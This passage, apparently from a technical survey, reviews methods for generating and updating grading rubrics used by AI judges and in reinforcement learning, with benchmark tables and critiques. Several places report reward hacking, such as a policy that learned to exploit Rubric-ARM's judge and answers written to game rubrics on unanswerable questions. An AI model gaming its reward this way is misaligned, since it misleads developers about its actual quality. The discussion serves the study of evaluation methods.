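The table compares C2 with an ordinary judge trained on the same preference labels but not on rubrics. The averages cover RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

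| Method | Tulu3-8B, RM-Bench | Tulu3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, no rubric | 64.9 | 55.0 | 81.3 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary judge, untrained model's rubrics | 64.2 | 52.8 | 81.3 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary judge, Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 77.7 | 70.4 | 84.6 | 78.4 |

With C2, Qwen3-8B gained 6.5 points on RM-Bench and matched the average it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size. It still scored higher on RewardBench 2 with the larger model's rubrics (73.9 versus 71.0). Tulu3-8B gained only 0.7 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 to 5.1 on the other three benchmarks. Its average remained 12 points below what it reached with the larger model's rubrics, so learning to reject bad rubrics evidently can't make up for a generator that rarely writes good ones.

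Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. On RewardBench, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 2.5 times as many votes from the ordinary judge as from C2, and C2 still scored 2 to 3 points higher.

Policies trained on C2's labels also scored higher than those trained on the ordinary judge's. Each judge selected preference pairs from eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers ran DPO on those pairs. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Tulu3 scored 25.0 with C2's pairs and 19.0 with the ordinary judge's. For Qwen3, the scores were 40.9 and 38.2.

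### Better rubrics or a better judge

The ablations replace either the generator or the judge with its ordinary version. They cover only RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so the top two rows of the table below show the main results averaged over the same three benchmarks.

| Generator | Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Untrained | Ordinary | 58.6 | 80.5 |
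| Trained | Ordinary | 62.7 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | C2 | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Trained | C2 | 64.5 | 83.5 |

For Tulu3, rubrics from the untrained generator lowered the ordinary judge's score by 2.8 points. Training either the generator or the judge more than made up for this, and training both added only another 1.2 points. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that the judge matters more than the generator, but for both models, training only the judge and training only the generator gave results less than a point apart.

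Removing misleading rubrics from training lowered the averages the most, to 60.9 and 80.7. For Tulu3, that is slightly worse than using no rubrics. But this version also replaced the generator's DPO with imitation of helpful rubrics, so the drop may not come from the missing examples alone.

The researchers also varied the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90% in the 300 pairs with graded rubrics. The ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. For Tulu3, the ordinary judge fell from 53% to 39% and C2 from 51% to 46%. The ordinary Tulu3 judge scored 50.3% without rubrics, which is higher than C2's 46%, so a weak judge may do better without rubrics when most of them are bad.

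C2's gains may also come from its training, which probably produced a better judge in general. In the Qwen3 result, C2 was right 70% of the time when nine in ten rubrics were bad, while the ordinary judge scored 61.0% on the same pairs without rubrics. Bad rubrics are unlikely to have caused that 9-point lead. Running C2's judge on every benchmark without rubrics would show how much of its gain depends on rubrics.

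The judge also makes mistakes that it can't avoid by refusing a rubric. In one example, the rubric included a correct warning against code that loops forever. The judge labeled the rubric helpful but mixed up the two responses and chose the one with the infinite loop.

### Guards that need no training

A developer can also limit rubrics to cases where the judge seems unsure. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had each judge compare a pair ten times without a checklist, and added one only if enough votes went to the less popular response. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of eight judges and six ways of writing checklists. It made no significant difference when the judges rated single responses. The method limits how often a bad checklist can do harm, but it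 doesn't identify bad checklists, and it uses them when the judge is undecided and therefore easiest to mislead.

Shen and colleagues try to repair misleading rubrics with Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which Li and colleagues adapted to pairwise verdicts. The method splits a criterion if more than two of eight sample responses meet it, and drops any criterion that favors a weaker model's output over a stronger model's. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 73.3% with these rubrics. The filter needs no preference labels, but it assumes that the stronger model gives the better response. Kong and colleagues found that this isn't always true.

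### Rubrics that name the winner

C2's generator, like CDRRM's, reads both responses before it writes a rubric, so it can pick a winner and write the rubric to match. Its training also favors any text that moves the judge towards the correct label, even a sentence such as "response B is better", which contains no criterion. A developer would learn very little from such rubrics about what the reward measures.

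One of the published examples comes close to this. A user asks how to make bubble solution, and response A includes vinegar. According to the rubric's analysis, B "excels in Completeness and Helpfulness", while A is incomplete and has an incorrect ingredient. The judge repeats these points, calls the rubric helpful and correctly chooses B. The questions that follow also fit this pair closely, since one is about having multiple detailed recipes, which B does, and another names vinegar as an ingredient to avoid.

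It isn't always clear what counts as a hint. In a math example, the rubric's question is whether the response gives the correct answer, 72, or an incorrect one such as 120. An expert could reasonably include the correct answer, but 120 is the rejected response's answer.

Hints may also explain why Qwen3-32B's rubrics helped Tulu3 so much. The rubrics raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 35.8% to 59.2% in C2's tests, which count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. General standards are unlikely to help that much on problems the judge struggles to solve, so the larger model's rubrics probably contained some of its own answers.

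*RORA* (2024) calls this problem label leakage, where an explanation restates the label and gives the evaluator a shortcut. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests for it by checking whether a model can guess the label from the explanation alone. To apply this test to C2, a developer would put each pair of responses in random order, generate the rubric, and ask a model to guess the winner from the rubric alone. If the rubric states only a standard, the model should guess correctly about 50% of the time.

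Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of HealthBench criteria alone, and the classifiers did better than chance. Clinicians had written those criteria, so the classifiers were probably learning which ones are hard to meet. Randomizing the order of the responses in a pair removes this clue, because a criterion's difficulty doesn't indicate which response is A and which is B.

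The same test can estimate how much of a rubric's benefit comes from hints. Suppose rubrics raise the judge's accuracy by 15 points overall. The developer splits the pairs into two equal groups by how confidently the model guessed the winner from the rubric alone. If accuracy rises by 25 points where the guess was confident and by 5 points where it was close to 50–50, hints probably account for most of the gain.

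This test would miss the reference to 120, because the number doesn't reveal which response is A. To catch such cases, the developer can apply the rubric to new responses to the same prompt. A real standard should still rank them accurately, but a warning about one response's mistake often won't apply to them. The developer can also remove the analysis and leave only the questions, to see whether the judge relies on the criteria or on the comparison that precedes them.

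The surest way to prevent hints is to hide the responses from the generator. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write rubrics from the instructions alone for this reason, and Liu and Wang do the same with a model. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard. Its prompt shows the generator four ranked answers but tells it not to mention the answers, their ranks or their scores.

Hiding all responses from the generator makes its rubrics worse, as the prompt-only results at the start showed. A compromise is to show the generator other responses to the same prompt, but not the two that the judge will compare. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight sample responses, accuracy on JudgeBench with its rubrics rose from 42.9% to 66.8%. For Llama 3.1 405B, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 56.0%, still slightly below its score with no rubric.

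## Adding criteria from comparisons during training

Even a good rubric becomes less useful as the policy learns from it. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed rubric of 21 criteria to train a model to carry out tasks in simulated apps. Within about 25 training steps, the model's attempts met around 95% of the criteria. A criterion that every response in a group meets gives GRPO no training signal, so most of the rubric had little further effect on training.

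Rewards can also stop distinguishing between responses because a rubric is too strict, but this seems to be rare. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined groups in which every response received the same score. The shared score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

The writer of a fixed rubric also can't anticipate behavior that first appears during training. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a policy that starts calling its own advice the most relevant, which can mislead a judge. *DR Tulu* (2025) raises a similar problem for models that search for information, which may find evidence the rubric's writer didn't know about. Several methods therefore compare the policy's current responses during training and use the comparisons to add criteria.

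### How OnlineRubrics works

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a rubric for each prompt, written by people or by a model. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The current policy writes several responses to the prompt, and a control model writes the same number. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model called the extractor reads one response from each, together with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric misses and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
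3. After eight such comparisons, a model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the current policy's responses on the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

The published algorithm clears the list of new criteria at the start of each step, so a criterion stays in use only if the extractor finds it again.

OnlineRubrics gives its extractor no preference labels. The extractor is instructed to find what makes one response better than the other and to watch for tricks that earn points without helping the user, but it judges which differences are improvements. When developers extract rubrics from labelled pairs, they can check whether the criteria reproduce people's choices. OnlineRubrics has no such check, so if the extractor is biased toward long, neatly organized answers, its criteria will probably reward them.

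Using the policy's previous version as the control worked about as well as using the starting model. A single update barely changes the policy, so comparing it with its previous version is almost like comparing two samples from the same model. The useful differences therefore seem to come largely from ordinary variation between samples rather than from what the policy has learned since training began.

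### The carbon dioxide example

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses both mention this and explain that calcium carbonate forms. Response A adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while response B adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but irrelevant. Both score 9 out of 9, so the comparison provides no training signal for GRPO.

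Suppose the extractor turns these differences into two criteria worth 3 and 2 points:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions limewater turning milky | 9 | yes | yes |
| States that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide | 3 | yes | no |
| Leaves out chemistry the user didn't ask about | 2 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **14/14** | **9/14** |

A now scores 1.00 and B scores 0.64. In a group of just these two responses, their advantages would be +1 and −1, so training would push the policy towards A and away from B.

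But the 3-point criterion rewards a false statement. Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a user whose reaction gives off sulfur dioxide could draw the wrong conclusion. Rezaei and colleagues present the claim as a desirable quality that the original rubric overlooked. The extractor could easily make the same mistake, because it is instructed to base new criteria on the responses but not to check whether the responses are right.

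Another of their examples shows how much influence the extractor can have. For a question about synthesizing a chemical, an expert wrote 20 criteria with 51 positive points in total. The extractor added 13 criteria worth 43 points, or 46% of the new maximum. Some repeat the expert's requirements in different words. Others conflict: one asks for only the necessary steps, while others reward advice about monitoring, purification and larger-scale production.

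### A bound on the error from missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Let g_true be the policy gradient under the true reward and g_rubric the gradient under the rubric. Then

|g_true − g_rubric| ≤ G · (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

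where G is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of the response's log-probability. The policy gradient averages that quantity multiplied by the reward, so the two gradients differ only because of the missing part of the reward. That part can never be larger than the total weight of the missing criteria. If both new criteria in the carbon dioxide example belong to the true reward, adding them lowers the bound from 5G to zero.

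This argument requires the added criteria to belong to the true reward. A false criterion with weight v adds an error of up to v · G. Suppose that only the 2-point criterion about irrelevant chemistry belongs to the true reward. Before the extractor adds anything, the bound is 2G. Afterwards, the rubric includes every criterion in the true reward, but the false 3-point criterion raises the bound to 3G.

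The bound also depends on the weights of missing criteria, but a missing criterion contributes to the actual error only if responses differ on it. If every response meets a missing criterion worth 5 points, adding it lowers the bound by 5G but leaves the average gradient unchanged. The derivation also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The derivation gives a reason to look for missing criteria, but only training results can show whether an extractor finds good ones.

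### Results with Qwen2.5-7B

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and math. In the table, the first three columns of results come from the general training and the last three from the expert training.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert rubric score | Expert win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
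|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

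The paper's text attributes the AlpacaEval score of 55.0 to the version with the starting model, but its table shows 54.0 for that version. Either way, much of the gain probably comes from longer responses. Compared with human rubrics alone, the two versions gained 7.6 and 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only 3.5 and 2.4 after adjusting for length. The human rubrics had already raised the unadjusted score by 16.4 points without improving the adjusted one.

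The expert rubric score is better evidence because it uses only human-written criteria. It rose from 39.2 to 41.5, so the extra criteria didn't make the policy worse at meeting the original ones, even though the extra criteria probably made up a large share of the points. The 1.9-point gain over human rubrics on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

It is less clear that the criteria need to come from pairs. Criteria from single responses raised the expert rubric score to 40.9, only 0.6 points below the best result with pairs, though pairs had a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. But in the single-response version, the extractor read only the starting model's responses, so its criteria couldn't reflect anything the policy learned during training. A fairer test would give the extractor single responses from the current policy.

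### Replacing saturated criteria

OnlineRubrics looks for new criteria at every step, even if the existing ones still work well. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes only criteria that no longer separate responses. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes eight video scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, that criterion can be replaced. GPT-5.4 reads the scripts and writes up to three replacements that target the remaining differences between them. The judge then rescores the same scripts, and the policy learns from the new scores in the same step.

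Each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces, so the other criteria keep their share of the reward. A criterion that all eight scripts fail stays in the rubric, because the policy may still have to learn it.

In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had requested for a ghost story. The replacement criterion was whether the story's events made sense together. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another script's score fell to zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

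Tian and colleagues tested the scripts on 12 fixed measures of quality and averaged the results over four training runs. The policy scored 63.7 out of 100 before training, 72.0 with fixed rubrics and 75.8 with RARE, whose replacements penalized flaws that the model had found in the scripts. The score was lower, at 74.0, when the replacements rewarded desirable qualities instead. Penalizing flaws may work better because it discourages each flaw without favoring one of the several ways to fix it.

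People also preferred RARE's scripts. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. A majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, and the other 9 were ties or had no majority. The students weren't professional screenwriters, but their judgments are still stronger evidence than language models' judgments alone.

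The weakness of RARE is its test for saturation. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight scripts in a group will meet it 43% of the time, so the method can remove a criterion that the policy hasn't mastered. Tian and colleagues checked 940 sets of replacements on fresh groups of eight scripts. At the end of the first pass through the data, at least one script lost points on the old criteria in 44.0% of groups and on the new criteria in 53.4%. The replacements were more useful, but many of the old criteria weren't yet saturated.

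Removing a saturated criterion also removes a safeguard, because the criterion would matter again as soon as one response failed it. In this experiment, 90.4% of scripts at the end of training still earned full marks on the old criteria, so relapses were uncommon. A developer worried about relapses, for instance on a safety criterion, can keep the old criterion alongside the new one, though this requires more judging.

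### Writing a new rubric for every group

Gandhi and colleagues write a new rubric for each group of attempts, so they don't have to decide which criteria to replace. The policy tries each task six times. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the task description, then reads each attempt and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds. The method then merges duplicates, judges the attempts, and drops every criterion that no attempt failed.

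The average pass rate was 67% to 74% in two training runs with these changing rubrics, compared with about 95% for fixed rubrics. The difference doesn't prove that the new criteria are more informative, because the method guarantees a lower rate. If each remaining criterion is one that at least one of six attempts fails, the pass rate can't be higher than 83%.

When a criterion applies to every attempt and all of them pass it, dropping it also has little effect by itself, because it already cancels out in GRPO. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from the newly written criteria.

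The full method also uses step credit, which directs more of the training signal to the steps that the judge cites in its verdicts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed on two test sets.

| Training | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric and step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| New rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 |
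| New rubrics and step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 |

The fixed rubric produced 11.7 of the full method's 15.9-point gain on normal tasks, even though the policy was passing most of its criteria after 25 steps. With 21 criteria, a 95% pass rate still leaves about one failure per attempt, which can be enough to rank the attempts. Using new rubrics alone raised the score by 1.0 point over the fixed rubric on normal tasks and lowered it by 1.2 on harder ones. New rubrics helped more when combined with step credit, probably because a specific criterion makes it easier to identify the step that went wrong.

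### Training the rubric writer against the policy

OnlineRubrics, RARE and the main version of DRACO use a separate model to write new criteria. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the rubric writer along with the policy. The two share a base model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the rubric writer writes four rubrics. A judge scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

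A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the standard deviation of the scores it gives the answers;
- how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning;
- how similar a judge finds it to a rubric written by experts;
- how much the answers improve on the experts' rubric after the policy revises them with the new one.

The first part of the reward makes the training adversarial. The rubric writer gets a higher reward for finding criteria that separate the policy's answers, and the policy then learns to meet them. But it would also reward a useless criterion, such as having an even number of words, if that happened to divide the answers. The last two parts guard against such criteria, but they require an expert rubric for every training question.

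On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 20.8 with EvoRubrics and 15.8 with the experts' fixed rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 23.0 and 20.5, respectively. Adapting the rubric writer explains only part of the gain, because a version with a frozen rubric writer also did better than the fixed rubrics. Averaging over several generated rubrics may have helped.

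Ding and colleagues also trained the smaller model without expert rubrics. It scored 18.9 on HealthBench Hard, but the share of FollowBench instructions it followed completely fell from 47.8% before training to 34.5%. With expert rubrics in the reward, that share rose to 53.9%. Criteria that separate answers can evidently improve performance on the training task while damaging other skills.

The same paper includes a rerun of OnlineRubrics with much worse results than the original. The smaller policy scored 5.9 on HealthBench Hard, down from 12.6 before training, while the larger one scored 20.2, close to the result with fixed rubrics. In the rerun, criteria accumulate from step to step, and the cost table includes only one extra model call per prompt, not eight comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run. The rerun is weak evidence against the original method, but it shows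 that adding criteria can do harm.

### Deciding when to update the rubric writer

RACE, Chen and colleagues' method, also uses one model to write both responses and rubrics, but it trains the two skills in separate phases. It switches from training response writing to training rubric writing when too many groups have high and nearly identical scores over several batches. It switches back when the reward for rubric writing stops improving.

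The method also distinguishes between two reasons for equal scores. If the responses themselves are nearly identical, a better rubric wouldn't help much, so RACE leaves the group out of training. If the responses differ, RACE blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In the next rubric phase, the model writes new rubrics for the prompt, and each one earns

reward = new gap / old gap, limited to between −1 and 1

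The gap is the score of the response that the old rubric ranked higher, minus the score of the other response. RACE uses an old gap of at least 0.05 to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The reward treats the old rubric's order as correct. Suppose the old rubric gave two responses 0.90 and 0.86, but the second is better. A new rubric that scores them 0.80 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward of 1, while one that scores them 0.60 and 0.80, the correct order, earns −1. If the old scores are equal, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. Training can therefore sharpen the old rubric's judgments, but the reward doesn't indicate which ones were wrong. Preference labels for some of the stored pairs would provide that information.

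Qwen3-8B averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks when trained with RACE and 71.3 with EvoLM, a method that switches phases every 50 steps. Both methods used 500 policy updates, but RACE used 200 rubric updates and EvoLM used 500. But the improvement depends heavily on the settings. Aiming for shorter phases lowered RACE's average to 71.4, and so did leaving fewer groups out of training. Even with the best settings, 24.5% of groups had identical scores.

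### Comparing the triggers and costs

The methods differ in how often they change the rubric and where they get the contrast that suggests new criteria:

| Method | When the rubric or its writer changes | Source of contrast | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | Current policy and control model | 26% more training time in the rerun |
| EvoRubrics | Every step | Four answers scored with four rubrics | 78% more training time |
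| DRACO | Every step | Six attempts at one task | $1,607 in judge calls for 100 steps |
| RARE | When eight responses all get full marks | The same eight responses | 7.8% more model calls |
| RACE | When saturation persists | Stored high- and low-scoring responses | Twice as many judge calls in a rubric update as in a policy update |

These costs come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. RARE is relatively cheap because it doesn't change the rubric until a criterion saturates. Gandhi and colleagues reduced DRACO's judge cost to $316 by using the policy's own model as the judge, but success on normal tasks fell from 85.3% to 81.1%, the same rate as with a fixed rubric and GPT-5.4. In a separate check, the cheaper judge marked as met 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as unmet.

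Changing the rubric more often doesn't guarantee better results. Tian and colleagues adapted RLER, the method from *DR Tulu*, to their video scripts. It keeps the original rubric and adds up to five new criteria, chosen because their scores vary the most. The policy trained this way scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for the one trained with fixed rubrics. The gap may partly reflect tuning, since researchers usually have less reason to tune a competing method than their own, but choosing criteria by the spread of their scores also has a weakness.

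*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a model that detects humor in videos. RLER's rubric writer copied two existing criteria word for word but reversed their signs. If a criterion gives a response 1 point and its copy takes 1 point away, the pair adds 0 to the total whether or not the response meets the criterion. Each criterion separates the responses by itself, so the filter may keep both, even though they cancel out. A developer should therefore check both the spread of a new criterion's own scores and whether adding it changes the spread of the total scores.

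### When scores change meaning

In the carbon dioxide example, response B's score fell from 1.00 to 0.64 although the response did not change. Once the rubric changes, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. A rising reward may mean that the policy has improved or that the criteria have become easier, and a falling reward may only mean that the criteria have become stricter.

GRPO can still use these rewards, because it compares responses to the same prompt under the same rubric. The problem arises when a developer compares scores from different steps, for example to choose the best saved version of the policy or to build preference pairs. Suppose a response from step 100 scored 0.9 and one from step 300 scored 0.7 under a stricter rubric. The second response could still be better, so the developer has to rescore both with the same rubric before marking one as chosen.

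Changing criteria also leave the policy without a fixed goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect with human trainers, who tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current ability. Such feedback behaves more like an advantage than a fixed reward. Criteria chosen to separate the policy's current responses also depend on its current ability, and they could move it back and forth between the same behaviors. An extractor might produce criteria that reward detail until the responses become too long, then brevity until they leave out something important, then detail again.

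Keeping the older criteria makes such reversals less likely, because the judge then has to consider both detail and brevity. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping general criteria such as factuality, safety and instruction following stable and adjusting more specific ones to the policy's ability. They note that researchers have few principled methods for deciding which criteria belong in each group.

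To measure progress, a developer needs a test that doesn't change with the rubric. Gandhi and colleagues used the fixed rubric to rescore the attempts from DRACO's training, which passed 91.3% of its criteria. This was close to the rate for policies trained on that rubric, so learning from new criteria hadn't made the policy forget the old ones.

Tian and colleagues used a more direct test for a version of RARE that revises one rubric shared by many prompts. They made two copies of a partly trained policy and trained one with the old rubric and the other with the revised one, using the same data in the same order. On the fixed quality measures, the copy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 higher after 20. Testing every revision this way would take a lot of compute, but a developer could test the first few to check whether the extractor's criteria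 for a better response agree with a standard that it didn't write.

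## Testing a rubric before training on it

The most direct test of a rubric is to train a copy of the policy on it, as Tian and colleagues did, but doing this for every candidate rubric is impractical for most developers. Other tests avoid this training by using responses that already exist or that a model can write quickly. These tests measure different properties, so a rubric can pass one and fail another.

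A rubric has discrimination if it ranks labelled pairs correctly, and fidelity if its criteria match what the task requires. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter in Spanish, and both responses in a labelled pair are in Spanish. The criterion "is written entirely in Spanish" doesn't help rank them, but if the rubric leaves it out, the policy can start writing in English without losing reward. Conversely, "has a confident tone" might pick the preferred letter even though the user never asked for confidence. Preference consistency, including the one-pair filter used in rubric extraction, measures only discrimination.

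### Discrimination and fidelity in ReVeR

Liu and Wang measured both properties before and after training a rubric generator on preferences. Their system, ReVeR, has a generator and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The generator reads only the prompt and writes mandatory requirements, called hard rules, and graded principles. The judge scores each response separately and can run short programs to check details such as word counts.

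The generator was first trained to imitate rubrics from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then trained with GRPO, using preference consistency as the reward. Neither model was given the responses or labels, but the labelled pairs still influenced the generator's rubrics through this reward.

Liu and Wang measured fidelity by comparing the generated criteria with expert-written ones for 542 RubricBench prompts. Recall is the share of expert criteria that a generated criterion matched, and precision is the share of generated criteria that matched an expert's. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

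| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of 11 test sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| F1 against expert criteria, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 against expert criteria, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of hard rules, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of hard rules, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

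Discrimination improved slightly while fidelity fell by 5 to 8 points. On the RubricBench prompts, preference accuracy barely changed, going from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the change in the rubrics.

The reward explains the change because a tie earned nothing. Hard rules are yes-or-no and can leave two responses tied, so the generator learned to write more principles, which are graded and usually break ties. Many of the expert criteria that disappeared were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, while the new principles named generic qualities such as accuracy. Verdicts that depended on principles were also wrong more often than those that depended on hard rules, which offset the benefit of having fewer ties.

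It is less clear how much the loss of fidelity matters for training. Liu and Wang used both versions of ReVeR to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With DPO, the policy averaged 57.9 with the more faithful rubrics and 57.4 with the less faithful ones. With GRPO, it averaged 56.6 with the more faithful rubrics and 57.4 with the less faithful ones.

Preference accuracy didn't reliably predict training results either. Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM on the same 11 test sets (66.3% versus 63.9%). But GRPO with Rubric-ARM lowered the policy's average score from 53.9 to 51.8, while GRPO with Rubric-RM raised it to 55.1. The policy appears to have learned to exploit Rubric-ARM's judge, a problem that tests on existing pairs can easily miss.

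### Model-written and human-written rubrics

RubricBench also measures how much poor criteria lower a judge's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge and the pairs the same and changed only the source of the rubric. The table shows accuracy for four of their seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
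| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap was especially large on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human-written ones, which specified when to refuse.

Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric. The models often wrote the wrong criteria. Five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion.

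One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and not to guess. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so the judge prefers a response that invents a rate of 3%. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on 150 questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. On 8% to 26% of these questions, depending on the generator, an unsupported answer written to exploit the rubric scored at least as high as an honest one.

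The gap between human and model rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. That choice also helps explain why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. Human-written rubrics aren't always useful, though. The lawyers in JudgmentBench did little better than chance with them.

Even with the human rubrics, accuracy peaked at about 85%, partly because judges misapplied them. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge correctly identified that one response lacked it, but still chose that response for its better explanation.

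ReVeR gives a clearer example of the same problem. A prompt required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and the rubrics from both ReVeR and Rubric-ARM included this rule. Response A had 16 p's and response B had 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose A in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge read the responses and chose B every time. When a rubric leads to a wrong verdict, a developer should check whether the judge made the mistake before rewriting the rubric.

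### Agreement with expert scores

A weakness of matching criteria by meaning is that the result depends on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), F1 fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. An alternative is to score the same responses with both rubrics and compare the rankings, since differently worded rubrics can still rank the same responses highest.

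Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, used this test on a method that improves rubrics without preference labels. Rubricon starts with five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, and calculates for each criterion

strong–weak edge = pass rate of the strong model − pass rate of the weak model

If the strong model's responses meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's 30%, the edge is 0.5. The method has four steps:

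1. **Sample.** A model writes five draft rubrics after reading the prompt, the strong model's responses and any reference material.
2. **Select.** The draft with the highest average edge becomes the starting rubric.
3. **Extend.** The model adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirements in the prompt that the rubric misses. It then writes deliberately poor responses, as well as one meant to meet every criterion. A reviewer that doesn't see the rubric lists their flaws and omissions, and the model turns these into new criteria.
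4. **Prune.** The method drops criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak response could meet.

The last two steps run a second time. A criterion that both models always meet has an edge of zero, so the −0.10 threshold keeps it, which helps fidelity. The edge, like the filter in Recursive Rubric Decomposition, relies on the strong model giving the better responses.

The researchers tested the rubrics on responses from eight other models, including some newer than the one that wrote the rubrics. Across four benchmarks with expert rubrics, the average rank correlation was 0.428, a relative improvement of 9% over the best alternative, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which reached 0.393. A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts.

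Choosing the best of five drafts raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. The first round of extending and pruning raised it to 0.408, and the second to 0.428. The largest gain in the first round, 0.026, came from writing deliberately poor responses and looking for flaws that the rubric missed.

Rubricon had no clear advantage in predicting human preferences. When the scores on a RubricBench pair differed by more than 0.10, it picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the next-best method. The generator from OpenRubrics reached 57.5%, even though its average correlation with expert rubrics was only 0.167. It was a much smaller model and was given only the prompt, but the comparison again shows that rubrics with similar preference accuracy can differ greatly.

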